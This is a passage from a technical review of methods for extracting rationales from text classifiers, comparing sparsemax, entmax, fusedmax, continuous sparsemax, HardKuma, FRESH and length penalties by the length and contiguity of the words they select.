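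Treviso and Martins reported the average number of words their classifiers selected. The percentages below give these averages as a share of the average text length or, for SNLI, the average premise length.

| Dataset | Average text length | Words, 1.5-entmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 130 | 60.61 (47%) | 23.86 (18%) |
| IMDB | 280 | 28.23 (10%) | 12.94 (5%) |
| AgNews | 38 | 5.65 (15%) | 4.14 (11%) |
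| SST | 19 | 4.65 (24%) | 2.59 (14%) |
| SNLI | 14 | 12.96 (93%) | 8.27 (59%) |

Lowering α from 2 to 1.5 lengthened the average rationale on all five datasets, so α does influence length in trained models. But the size of the effect was hard to predict, ranging from 1.4 times as many words on AgNews to 2.5 times on Yelp.

The same function also selected very different amounts of text on different datasets. IMDB reviews are more than twice as long as Yelp reviews, but sparsemax selected about half as many words from them. This may be because the Yelp task has five classes and the IMDB task only two, so a Yelp classifier may need more evidence. On SNLI, 1.5-entmax kept almost the entire premise, so its selection hardly narrows down the explanation.

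Guerreiro and Martins measured how much rationale length varies when only the random seed changes. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters. They trained their sparsemax rationalizer with five seeds per dataset and compared it with other methods that used a fixed length.

| Dataset | Average share selected by sparsemax | Range over five seeds | Fixed length in other methods |
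|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.17 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.20 |
| AgNews | 0.13 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | 0.02 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.20 |
| Beer reviews | 0.11 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.10 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.15 |

On SST, the seed with the longest rationales selected almost twice as much text as the seed with the shortest, while the F1 score for the predictions stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. Models that predict about equally well can therefore select quite different amounts of text, as expected when the loss has no term for length.

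The distance from the desired length is a bigger problem than the variation between seeds. Sparsemax came close to the target length on the beer reviews, but only by chance, since it was not given the target. On the hotel reviews it consistently selected about 3 percent of the text, while the other methods used 15 percent. People had marked around 10 percent of the words in those reviews. Even if every word sparsemax selected were among them, its F1 score for overlap would be at most about 0.46. The measured score averaged 0.17, so the short length explains only part of the poor agreement.

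Both sets of figures are averages over many texts, so they do not show how much individual rationales vary in length.

### Normalising the scores or choosing the scale for each text

The argument against a fixed temperature depends on the scorer being able to rescale its outputs. The best reply is to normalise the scores of each text, for instance to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that multiplying them all by four would have no effect.

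Normalisation fixes the scale of the scores but not the shape of their distribution. Three lists of scores for a ten-word text, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, show how much that shape can still vary.

| Scores of the ten words | Words selected by sparsemax |
|---|---|
| one at 3, nine at −1/3 | 1 |
| five at 1, five at −1 | 5 |
| nine at 1/3, one at −3 | 9 |

The scorer can therefore still make the rationale short or long. Normalising the scores and then tuning a temperature will probably make the lengths more stable, but will not set a limit on them.

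Laha and colleagues proposed a partial form of normalisation called sparsehourglass. Their motivation was that sparsemax gives the second item all the weight for the scores (0, 1) and also for (100, 101), although the relative difference is tiny in the second case. Sparsehourglass multiplies the scores by the following factor before applying sparsemax:

(1 + n·q) / (|s_1 + … + s_n| + n·q)

A very large q gives ordinary sparsemax. With q = 0, the factor divides the scores by the absolute value of their sum, so rescaling them no longer changes the output. In the four-word example, the sum is 1.9 and the function selects three words.

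But adding a constant to all scores, which has no effect under sparsemax, now changes the length. Adding 1 to each score raises the sum to 5.9, which shrinks the factor to 0.17 and brings all four words into the support. Subtracting 0.45 from each lowers the sum to 0.1, which raises the factor to 10 and leaves only one word. The scorer can thus control the length through a constant offset instead of the scale. Complete scale invariance also makes training less stable. Laha and colleagues point out that any completely scale-invariant function is undefined when all scores are zero, and that its weights can change arbitrarily fast as the scores change.

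The scale can also be different for each text. Vasylenko and colleagues adapted it for long texts, where the spread of the scores tends to grow with the number of words and a fixed temperature makes attention too concentrated. Their method, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the text's length and content. They trained models to retrieve stored values from sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on sequences about a thousand times longer. Accuracy was 95.3 percent with ASEntmax and 9.3 percent with ordinary 1.5-entmax. But the model learns the factor from its training task, so the user still cannot control the number of selected words.

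A fixed rule that computes the scale from the scores can limit the number of selected words. For a budget of B words, the rule could leave the scores unchanged if d_(B+1) is at least 1, and otherwise divide them by d_(B+1). The word ranked B+1 then falls outside the support, unless it is tied with every word above it. With B = 2 and the four scores multiplied by 1/4, sparsemax alone would select all four words. The rule divides the scores by d_3 = 0.375, which leaves two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The scorer cannot undo this by shrinking its outputs, because d_(B+1) shrinks with them.

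Bałazy, Struski and colleagues (2023), in *r-softmax*, developed a related method that also computes a cut-off from each text's own scores. The user chooses r, the share of weights that should be zero. The function finds the r-quantile q, the value that separates this share of the lowest scores from the rest, and computes:

a_i = w_i·exp(s_i) / (w_1·exp(s_1) + … + w_n·exp(s_n)), with w_i = max(s_i − q, 0)

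With r = 0.5, the cut-off in the four-word example is 0.6, halfway between the second and third scores, and the weights are (0.73, 0.27, 0, 0). Multiplying the scores by 4 changes the weights to (0.87, 0.13, 0, 0), and multiplying them by 1/4 gives (0.68, 0.32, 0, 0), but the support always has two words. The weights still sum to 1, so r-softmax shows that attention on the simplex can have a set length. Ties can make it fail, because if the cut-off equals the highest score, every w_i is zero and the formula divides by zero.

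The same paper also describes a simpler variant, t-softmax, which gives zero weight to every word whose score is at least t below the highest. With t = 1, it selects three words in the example, but only one if the scorer multiplies its outputs by four. A fixed gap, like a fixed temperature, cannot set the number of selected words because the scorer can rescale its outputs, whereas a quantile moves with the scores.

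Bałazy and colleagues used r-softmax with a chosen r inside a pretrained language model and reported better results on most of the language tasks they tried. They did not test it for extracting rationales. Its main drawback there would be that it fixes the share of words selected instead of setting an upper limit. With r = 0.8, a 280-word review gets a 56-word rationale even if one sentence is enough to determine its sentiment, whereas sparsemax could select only a few words.

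## Why the selected words need not be adjacent

Plain sparsemax does not control how many words are selected or whether they are adjacent. In the nine-word film review, it selected "not" and "dragged" but left out "good", even though "good" directly follows "not" and completes its meaning. The sparsemax formula uses the words' scores but not their positions, so being next to a selected word does not increase a word's weight.

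### Shuffling the scores shuffles the weights

Martins and Astudillo proved that softmax and sparsemax both commute with permutations. If P is any reordering of a list, then for all scores z:

sparsemax(P z) = P sparsemax(z)

Shuffling the scores and then applying sparsemax gives the same result as applying sparsemax first and shuffling the weights in the same way. For example, the scores (1, 0.3, 1, 0, 0) give the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), so the rationale is the first and third words. Swapping the second and third scores gives (1, 1, 0.3, 0, 0) and the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), so the rationale is the first two words, which are adjacent. The threshold and the number of selected words are the same in both cases, so sparsemax does not favor the adjacent pair.

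The selected words need not be adjacent because the algorithm first sorts the scores, which discards their positions. Entmax and r-softmax don't use positions either, and changing the temperature does not help.

Any contiguity must therefore come from the scorer. If k selected words fell at random positions in a text of n words, they would form k(n − k + 1)/n separate pieces on average. For an IMDB review of 280 words with 13 selected, that is 12.4 pieces, so nearly every selected word would stand alone. A trained scorer will probably produce fewer pieces, because it reads the words in order and a recurrent encoder gives neighbouring words related hidden states.

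Training encourages the scorer to select neighbouring words only when this reduces the prediction error. If the model averages hidden states, selecting "not" as well as "good" in "not good" may not reduce the error. Even if the model masks its input words, keeping an uninformative word between two informative ones doesn't help the prediction.

### How fusedmax links neighbouring words

Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, added a term that compares neighbouring weights. They called the resulting function fusedmax:

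fusedmax(z) = the list a in the simplex that minimises ½·[(a_1 − s_1/γ)² + … + (a_n − s_n/γ)²] + λ·(|a_2 − a_1| + … + |a_n − a_(n−1)|)

The part in square brackets is the sparsemax objective with a temperature γ. The second sum is the total variation of the weights, and the penalty λ (unrelated to the λ in sparsegen) sets how much it counts. If λ is zero, fusedmax is the same as sparsemax.

The computation has two steps:

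1. Minimise the same expression over all lists of numbers, ignoring the simplex. The result is a smoothed version of the scores.
2. Apply sparsemax to the smoothed scores.

Handling the two parts of this minimisation problem one after the other gives the exact answer, which is not usually true of such problems. It works here because step 2 subtracts the same threshold from every smoothed score and sets negative results to zero. Equal neighbours stay equal, and a lower-scoring word never overtakes a higher-scoring one, so the balance between neighbours from step 1 still holds.

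Step 1 merges neighbouring words into groups that share one value. For a group of m words, this value is the mean of their scores, plus λ/m for each neighbouring group with a higher value and minus λ/m for each with a lower value. Step 2 then keeps or drops whole groups. The table shows the results for the scores (1, 0.3, 1, 0, 0) with γ = 1.

| Penalty λ | Smoothed scores | Weights | Words selected |
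|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0, 0 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.567, 0.567, 0.567, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.307, 0.307, 0.307, 0.04, 0.04 | all five |
| 0.92 | 0.46 for every word | 0.2 for every word | all five |

With λ = 0.5, the first three words form a group with a lower neighbour on one side, so each gets the value (2.3 − 0.5)/3 = 0.6. The last two words form a group with a higher neighbour, so each gets (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. This is just below the sparsemax threshold of 0.267, so they are excluded. With λ = 0.6, the value of the last two words rises to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.26, so they enter the rationale even though their original scores are zero.

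For these scores, fusedmax selects exactly the first three words if λ is between about 0.06 and 0.52. On the film review, with λ = 0.5, it also selects the sensible rationale that sparsemax missed, giving "dragged" a weight of 0.67 and "not" and "good" 0.17 each. "Not" scores higher than both of its neighbours, so the penalty lowers its score from 3 to 2, the same as "good".

However, the penalty does not guarantee contiguity. For any λ, fusedmax can return any list of weights if the scorer produces suitable scores. With λ = 0.5, the scores (1, −1, 1.5, −0.5, 0) give (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), the same non-contiguous selection as before. The scorer can also weaken the penalty's effect by scaling up its scores. Multiplying the scores in the table by ten, with λ still at 0.5, gives (0.75, 0, 0.25, 0, 0).

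### The original results

Niculae and Blondel tested fusedmax on SNLI, translation and summarising news sentences, with λ = 0.1 throughout. They also tested oscarmax, a related function that encourages equal weights for groups of words anywhere in the text. For summarisation, the table gives ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference.

| Attention | SNLI accuracy (%) | ROUGE-L, DUC 2004 | ROUGE-L, Gigaword |
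|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.66 | 24.47 | 32.92 |
| Sparsemax | 82.39 | 24.96 | 33.64 |
| Fusedmax | 82.41 | 25.55 | 33.69 |
| Oscarmax | 81.76 | 25.14 | 33.03 |

Fusedmax beat sparsemax on SNLI by 0.02 percentage points, or about two of the 9,824 test pairs. Its gain on DUC 2004, a set of 500 news articles with four human summaries each, is larger. Fusedmax also beat oscarmax on all three measures, which suggests that grouping neighbouring words helps more than grouping words in general. In translation, every attention function came within one BLEU point of the best. Fusedmax therefore loses little or no accuracy on these tasks, and on SNLI it trained as fast as sparsemax.

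Summarisation suits fusedmax particularly well because the model computes a new list of weights for each word it writes, and one word of a summary often condenses a whole phrase of the source. A text classifier has only one list of weights, and its evidence may be in several places.

Niculae and Blondel supported their claim of better interpretability with examples, not a reader study. In one, the hypothesis is "No one is dancing", and the premise describes a band playing at a concert while the audience dances. They point out that fusedmax selects the meaningful segment "band is playing". This phrase is readable, but the contradiction comes from the dancing audience.

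### Why the penalty favours long rationales

Total variation behaves differently on attention weights than on a mask of zeros and ones. Suppose a block of m words in the middle of a text shares all the weight equally. Each has a weight of 1/m, so the weights rise by 1/m at the start of the block and fall by 1/m at the end. The total variation is 2/m, which shrinks as the block grows. If the block covers the whole text, the weights never change and the total variation is 0.

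In a mask, every selected word has the value 1, so a block in the middle of the text adds 2 to the penalty, whatever its length. The table compares the two for a text of 20 words. It assumes that the selected words have equal weights and that no block includes the first or last word unless the whole text is selected.

| Selection | Total variation of the weights | Total variation of the mask |
|---|---|---|
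| One word | 2 | 2 |
| Five separate words | 2 | 10 |
| One block of five words | 0.4 | 2 |
| Two blocks of five words | 0.4 | 4 |
| The whole text | 0 | 0 |

Total variation on the mask counts the blocks. On attention weights, two blocks of five words have the same penalty as one, because each word then has half the weight. The penalty is 2/m for any number of equally weighted blocks of length m, so it favors longer blocks but does not discourage having many of them.

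The effect on length also shows in the full objective. With γ = 1, minimising the fusedmax expression is the same as maximising a quantity that, for one block of m equal weights inside the text, equals:

(mean score of the block) − (½ + 2λ)/m

The subtracted term shrinks as m grows, so it always favours a longer block. In sparsemax this term is only 0.5/m, while here, at λ = 0.7, it is 1.9/m, almost four times as large. The block stays short only if the scores fall steeply enough at its edges.

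A mask also allows a separate penalty on length, but the same penalty has no effect on attention weights. A user of fusedmax who raises λ to get fewer fragments may therefore get a longer rationale, with no such penalty to shorten it.

The conflict disappears if something else fixes the number of selected words. The total variation of equal weights on K words in g blocks is 2g/K, so for a fixed K, fewer blocks always mean lower total variation. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes a layer that selects k items and adds a bonus whenever two neighbours are both selected. When k = 1, the permitted outputs form the simplex, and the bonus has no effect because there is no pair to reward. The bonus can reward adjacency once k is 2 or more, but the outputs are then no longer in the simplex.

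### Lengths measured with fusedmax

Guerreiro and Martins believed they were the first to use fusedmax to extract rationales. They trained it with five seeds per dataset, as they did with sparsemax.

| Dataset | Average share selected by fusedmax | Range over five seeds | Range for sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.60 | 0.14–1.0 | 0.13–0.23 |
| AgNews | 0.32 | 0.10–0.66 | 0.11–0.15 |
| IMDB | 0.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 |
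| Beer reviews | 0.26 | 0.03–0.98 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.04 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.02–0.04 |

On SST, one seed produced rationales covering 14 percent of the text, and another selected the whole text. On the beer reviews, the share ranged from 3 to 98 percent. Prediction quality barely changed, with the F1 score on SST between 0.81 and 0.82 and the squared error on the beer reviews between 0.017 and 0.019, so a user who trained only one model and checked only its accuracy could end up with a rationale that explains nothing.

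Guerreiro and Martins attribute the instability to fusedmax pushing adjacent words towards equal weights, which can make the rationale degenerate when the weights are similar across the whole text. This fits the calculation above, in which the whole text has the lowest possible total variation. They set λ to 0.7, seven times the value Niculae and Blondel used. The two settings are hard to compare, though, because Guerreiro and Martins also divided the scores by a temperature of 0.05 to 0.2, which weakens the penalty relative to the scores.

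The gradient may also help explain why some seeds never recover. During backpropagation, step 1 gives every word in a group the average of the group's gradients. This can help a word with a low score, such as the second word in the five-word example, because it receives the same gradient as its neighbours. But if a single group makes up the whole support, each of the m selected words has a weight of exactly 1/m. Small changes to the scores then do not change any weight, so the average gradient is zero.

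A text whose words have all merged into one group therefore gives the scorer no gradient through the attention weights. Plain sparsemax does not average within groups, so equal weights over the whole text would still produce a gradient. At the start of training, the words' scores often differ little, so fusedmax could merge all the words of a short text before the scorer has learned anything.

The measured lengths are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. The average share of text selected is largest on SST and AgNews, which have short texts, and smallest on IMDB, whose texts are much longer. On IMDB, fusedmax selected about as little text as sparsemax, so its penalty does not always produce long rationales.

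Fusedmax did not consistently agree with human annotators better than sparsemax either. In the beer and hotel datasets, annotators had marked whole sentences, which should favour a method that selects unbroken text. On the hotel reviews, the F1 score for overlap with the marked words averaged 0.25 for fusedmax and 0.17 for sparsemax. On the beer reviews, sparsemax scored higher, with 0.48 against 0.39 for fusedmax.

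### Selecting one interval by construction

Martins, Farinhas and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse and Continuous Attention Mechanisms*, took a different approach that always selects a single unbroken interval. They treat the text as a line from 0 to 1 and replace the list of weights with a density, a curve over that line with an area of 1 beneath it. The model computes only a centre μ and a variance σ², which define a score for every point t:

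score(t) = −(t − μ)² / (2σ²)

Softmax turns this score into a normal distribution, which is positive everywhere. Sparsemax subtracts a constant and cuts off the negative part, which leaves a piece of a parabola. The density is positive only between μ − h and μ + h, where:

h = (3σ²/2)^(1/3)

With σ = 0.05, h is 0.155, so the interval covers 31 percent of the text, or about 87 words of a 280-word review. A designer could limit the interval to a tenth of the text by capping σ² at 0.000083, which would keep h from exceeding 0.05. Martins and colleagues instead let the model learn σ² freely.

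Continuous sparsemax came close to the accuracy of ordinary attention on IMDB, scoring between 89.63 and 90.90 percent depending on its settings, compared with 90.58 for ordinary sparsemax and 90.78 for softmax. A combined model that adds the outputs of ordinary and continuous sparsemax attention scored highest, at 90.98 to 91.18 percent. In that model, words outside the interval can still affect the prediction through the ordinary attention, so the interval alone is not the rationale.

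A single interval is a poor fit for evidence in several places. To include both "not good" and "dragged" in the film review, it must also include "and the plot", which lengthens the rationale from three words to six. The combined model has a more serious problem, because it takes μ and σ² from the mean and variance of the positions under ordinary attention. Suppose ordinary attention puts half its weight one tenth of the way through a text and half nine tenths of the way through. Then μ is 0.5, σ² is 0.16 and h is 0.62, so the interval covers the entire text and has its highest density in the middle, where ordinary attention put no weight.

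Martins and colleagues found a similar weakness with questions about images. Continuous attention could perform poorly when the relevant objects were far apart, for instance when the model had to count them. They suggest using mixtures of densities or several attention heads, which would allow more than one interval. In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Sparse and Continuous Attention Mechanisms*, one reviewer questioned the assumption of a single peak, and several doubted that treating text as continuous has clear benefits. Martins and colleagues recommend user studies before anyone deploys such a system.

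The method also weakens the guarantee that a word with exactly zero weight has no effect on the result. To get a value at every point of the line, the model fits a smooth curve to the hidden states of all the words, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. It then averages this curve over the interval. Every hidden state helps determine the curve's coefficients, so a word outside the interval can still affect the average.

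The curve is also coarse, because Martins and colleagues built it from bell-shaped functions with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, or 28 and 140 words in a 280-word review. Even within an interval narrow enough to contain only "not good", the curve would therefore depend on the hidden states of many surrounding words.

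## Controlling length and contiguity with penalties, sampling or truncation

Penalties on length and breaks work on a mask of zeros and ones, although they fail on attention weights. Several methods therefore drop the requirement that the weights sum to 1 and give each word its own value between 0 and 1. A mask of zeros and ones is hard to train, however, because a yes-or-no choice has no useful derivative.

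### Penalising a sampled mask

The rationalizer of Lei and colleagues has a generator, which selects words, and a predictor, which sees only the selected words. For each training text:

1. The generator reads the whole text and gives every word a probability of selection.
2. It draws a 0 or a 1 for each word according to these probabilities. This gives the mask z.
3. The predictor reads the words with the value 1 and predicts the rating.
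4. Training reduces the following cost:

cost = (prediction − rating)² + λ_1·(z_1 + … + z_n) + λ_2·(|z_2 − z_1| + … + |z_n − z_(n−1)|)

In one version, the generator samples whether to keep each word independently of the others. In another, a recurrent network makes each choice depend on the earlier ones, which helps the generator select phrases.

Each additional selected word adds λ_1 to the penalty, and each additional fragment inside the text adds 2λ_2. The table shows these penalties for "The acting was not good and the plot dragged", with λ_2 set to twice λ_1, as Lei and colleagues did for beer reviews.

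| Selection | Words | Changes between neighbours | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not", "dragged" | 2 | 3 | 8λ_1 |
| "not good", "dragged" | 3 | 3 | 9λ_1 |
| "not good and the plot dragged" | 6 | 1 | 8λ_1 |
| The whole review | 9 | 0 | 9λ_1 |

Adding "good" raises the penalty by only λ_1, because it extends an existing fragment. Filling the gap with "and the plot" adds 3λ_1 for the words and removes 4λ_1 for the breaks. At this ratio, joining two fragments lowers the penalty whenever fewer than four words separate them. The empty selection has the lowest penalty, and only the prediction error keeps it from being chosen.

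The user of this method sets a penalty per selected word, λ_1, rather than the number of words to select. Lei and colleagues tried values of λ_1 from 0.0002 to 0.0004. The beer reviews average 145 words, so at 0.0003 selecting 13 percent of a review adds about 0.006 to the loss, which is similar in size to their full-text model's squared error of 0.0087. They tuned the penalty by hand until the models selected about 13 percent of the text for a beer's look and 7 percent for its smell and mouthfeel. In a second task, finding similar questions in a technical forum, two runs of the recurrent version with different settings selected 11.6 and 32.8 percent of the text.

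### Why sampling makes training unstable

A text of n words has 2^n possible masks, far too many to compute the expected cost exactly. Lei and colleagues estimate its gradient from a few sampled masks, using the identity:

gradient of expected cost = average over masks of [cost(z) · gradient of log p(z)]

If the draws are independent and each probability p_i is a logistic function of word i's score, one sampled mask contributes cost · (z_i − p_i) to the gradient with respect to that score.

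This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a word has a selection probability of 0.5, and the cost is 0.30 with the word and 0.32 without it. The true gradient is −0.005, so training should raise the word's score slightly. A single sample gives 0.15 if it includes the word and −0.16 if it does not. Both are at least thirty times the true gradient in magnitude, and the first, which occurs half the time, has the wrong sign. Training would need to average almost a thousand samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the true gradient.

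Subtracting a baseline helps a great deal in this example. With the average cost of 0.31 as the baseline, both samples give exactly −0.005. In a real text, each sample's cost also depends on the choices for all the other words, and a baseline cannot remove that noise. Lei and colleagues suggested variance reduction of this general kind. Guerreiro and Martins used a moving average as the baseline, but the model still tended to select either the whole text or nothing.

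The expected gradient for a word's score is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two costs, where p is the probability of selecting the word. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so training hardly changes even a useful word's probability once it is near 0 or 1.

The generator and the predictor also depend on each other, which Dai and Goebel (2026) call a "chicken and egg" problem in *Learn from A Rationalist*. The generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to become competent. Until the predictor can use any of the words, each selected word only increases the loss, which may be how a length penalty empties the rationale early in training.

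Lei and colleagues did get good results. Their learning curves show a few epochs (passes over the training data) of poor selections, after which the models found the relevant sentences. Others have had more trouble. Jain and colleagues softened the length penalty to:

λ_1 · max(0, share selected − d)

where d is the desired share, so that the model pays nothing until it exceeds d. They tried 20 combinations of the two penalty weights, and many runs still ended with the entire document or with no words at all. They had to repeat the search whenever they wanted a different length. Even with the best weights, the F1 score for predictions on the SST sentences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five random seeds when they kept the top-scoring words.

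### HardKuma and the average target

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with a distribution that can return exactly 0, exactly 1 or a value in between. They called it HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the interval between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The generator computes a and b for each word and then draws the mask value z:

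1. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
3. Stretch the range, for example to between −0.1 and 1.1, by computing t = −0.1 + 1.2·k.
4. Set z to 0 if t is negative, to 1 if t is above 1, and to t otherwise.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.05 gives t = −0.09, so z = 0. A draw of u = 0.5 gives z = 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives t = 1.08, so z = 1. For this word, z has a 16 percent chance of being exactly 0 and a 21 percent chance of being exactly 1.

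All the randomness is in u. For a fixed u, a value strictly between 0 and 1 changes smoothly with a and b, so backpropagation can pass through the sample. A word whose value is exactly 0 or 1 gets no gradient from the prediction on that draw, much like a word outside the support of sparsemax, but its value may fall between 0 and 1 on the next draw. The gradients still contain sampling noise, though Guerreiro and Martins suggest that there is less of it than with the earlier estimator.

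The penalties don't need samples at all when the words are independent. With the stretched range above, the chance of a zero is:

P(z_i = 0) = 1 − (1 − (1/12)^a)^b

The expected number of selected words is the sum of 1 − P(z_i = 0) over the text. The expected number of breaks between two neighbouring words with selection probabilities p and q is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Both formulas are smooth in a and b. For the beer reviews, however, Bastings and colleagues let each word's a and b depend on the values already drawn for earlier words, so the expectations hold only for that particular draw.

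#### Adjusting the price during training

HardKuma's second innovation is that the user can state a target share r instead of a price per word. The objective is:

prediction loss + λ·(R − r)

where R is the expected share of selected words. Training changes the network to make this objective smaller and changes λ to make it larger. While the model selects too much, R − r is positive and λ rises, which makes each word more expensive. When the model selects too little, λ falls. It can even become negative, and the penalty then turns into a reward for selecting more.

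On the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues report that the model extracted exactly the shares they specified, 13, 7 and 7 percent. On SNLI, they applied the method to the links between the words of two sentences, and a target of 10 percent gave 8.5 percent. They also tried the adjustment with ordinary yes-or-no draws, but it was unstable and could end with all words selected. Their formula also allows a target for the number of breaks, but on the beer reviews they chose the contiguity weight by hand from four values.

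The target constrains the average share of words selected, not the share in any single text. A model meets a target of 10 percent if it selects 2 percent of the words in half the texts and 18 percent in the others. The average is also taken over random draws, which the model makes only during training. At test time, it gives each word the most likely of three outcomes: 0, 1 or an intermediate value. If every word has a 90 percent chance of being 0, the expected share is 10 percent, but this rule sets them all to 0, leaving an empty rationale.

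Guerreiro and Martins measured the lengths that HardKuma produced with five seeds per dataset.

| Dataset | Average share selected by HardKuma | Range over five seeds | Fixed length in other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.15 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.20 |
| AgNews | 0.19 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.20 |
| Beer reviews | 0.08 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.10 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.09 | 0.07–0.12 | 0.15 |

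Some seeds produced models that selected nothing. On the beer reviews, the average was 0.08, close to the usual 0.10, but individual models ranged from 0.00 to 0.17. Plain sparsemax, which has no length target, varied less on the same reviews, from 0.09 to 0.13. The mismatch between expected shares and the test-time rule could explain the empty rationales, though Guerreiro and Martins do not identify a cause. They also do not list HardKuma's targets separately. If its target for IMDB was 20 percent, as it was for the other methods, the model missed it by a wide margin.

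The changing penalty weight also makes it harder to decide when to stop training. Rationale length can vary widely from epoch to epoch, and Guerreiro and Martins found that early stopping, which ends training when validation performance no longer improves, often favoured models that selected almost all of the text. They therefore trained HardKuma for the maximum number of epochs. HardKuma needed careful tuning on each dataset, but much less than the models that sample binary choices.

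### Truncating after scoring

A simpler way to fix the length is to score the words and keep only k of them. The top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring words, and the contiguous rule keeps the span of k neighbouring words with the highest total score. On the film review with k = 2, the top-k rule selects the misleading pair "not" and "dragged", while the contiguous rule selects "not good".

Truncation guarantees the chosen length in every text, and the second rule also guarantees a single span. But a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the selection, so the selection's derivative with respect to the scores is zero, and the scorer can't be trained by backpropagating the predictor's loss through the truncation.

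#### Training a separate predictor

Jain and colleagues avoid this problem in FRESH by training the parts one after the other:

1. They train a first classifier on the full texts and use it only to score the words, by attention or by gradients.
2. They truncate every text to its top k words or its best span. Optionally, they also train an extractor to imitate these selections.
3. They train a new classifier from scratch on the truncated texts alone.

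Jain and colleagues take the attention scores from BERT, using the weights from its classification token to all other tokens in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads. These scores need not explain the first classifier faithfully, because the rationale is meant to explain the second classifier and is its only input. No step needs sampling. The method also removes the pressure towards a hidden code, since the first classifier is not trained to encode information for the second. However, the first classifier still reads the whole text, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected these particular words or how the second classifier uses them.

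The drawback is that the selection never adapts to the predictor that uses it. How much this matters depends on the text and the length of the rationale. On long film reviews, 30 percent of the text gave an F1 score of 0.94, against 0.95 for the full text. On SST, where sentences average 17 words and 20 percent is about three words, the best score was 0.81, against 0.90 for the full text.

A fixed share also gives easy and difficult texts rationales of the same proportional length. Jain and colleagues tried instead a shared budget for the whole dataset, which let some texts have longer rationales than others. They concluded that the results did not differ significantly from those with a fixed share per text. For single spans, however, the shared budget gave a lower average score in all ten comparisons, by up to 4.3 percentage points on AgNews, and five of these differences were significant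 at the 5 percent level. Longer rationales for difficult texts may be a good idea, but comparing raw scores between texts does not seem to identify the difficult ones well.

#### Truncating only at test time

Some experiments apply the same cut to a model trained without it. Jain and colleagues had to do this to compare FRESH with the earlier rationalizers, which had collapsed to selecting everything or nothing. Guerreiro and Martins did it with the yes-or-no models for the same reason.

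This gives the rationale the right length, but a predictor trained on nearly complete texts now receives only a few words. The ranking may also be poor. If the generator gives every word a selection probability close to 1, training has probably done little to order those probabilities meaningfully, and the top k words may be close to arbitrary.

Performance can drop most with spans. In Guerreiro and Martins's experiments, the original yes-or-no model averaged an F1 score of 0.84 on IMDB with the top words and 0.65 with the best span. In FRESH, where the predictor trains on the same kind of rationale it later receives, the two rules never differed by more than 5 points on any dataset, and the span was sometimes better. The datasets and encoders differ, so training on spans may not explain the whole contrast.

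HardKuma also did poorly when Guerreiro and Martins truncated its output, and they call its own test-time rule critical to good performance. With that rule and careful tuning, it scored 0.80 on SST. Jain and colleagues reported 0.59 to 0.60 using truncation and the default settings. Their encoder was also different, but a low score with truncated output is weak evidence against a rationalizer used as its designers intended.

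### Penalising the distance from a target length

Later rationalizers often keep the mask and the penalty but include the desired length in the penalty. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the usual regulariser as two terms, one that moves the share of the input selected towards a preset level and one that encourages coherence.

Dai and Goebel use a squared distance, without a term for contiguity:

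λ · (number of selected words − p·n)²

where p is the target share and n the length of the text. In contrast to HardKuma's constraint, this penalty compares each text with the target. Two texts with 2 and 18 percent selected no longer cancel out. It also works in both directions, unlike the one-sided penalty of Jain and colleagues, so the model has a reason to add words to a rationale that is already sufficient.

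The penalty still sets no limit on rationale length. On IMDB, where Dai and Goebel cut or pad the reviews to 256 tokens, a target of 10 percent means 25.6 tokens. With λ = 0.0001, a value within the range they tested, selecting ten tokens too many adds 0.01 to the loss, and selecting fifty too many adds 0.25. The total loss of their models on the development data was roughly 0.25 to 0.4, so a large excess raises the loss substantially but a small one barely changes it.

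The measured lengths are consistent with this. A small version of BERT selected 13.2 percent of the text on average with the smallest λ, and between 9.3 and 11.3 percent with larger values. For the final comparison, Dai and Goebel lowered this model's target to 9.5 percent and obtained 10.3. Their other models without a teacher averaged 9.7 and 10.2 percent with a target of 10. These averages are close to the targets, but they do not show how much the length varies from text to text.

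The method still relies on sampling. The generator adds random noise to its scores for selecting and not selecting each word, applies softmax and rounds the result to 0 or 1. Backpropagation ignores the rounding, so the gradients are approximate as well as noisy. Lowering the softmax temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training moves the softmax values closer to 0 and 1, so rounding changes them less.

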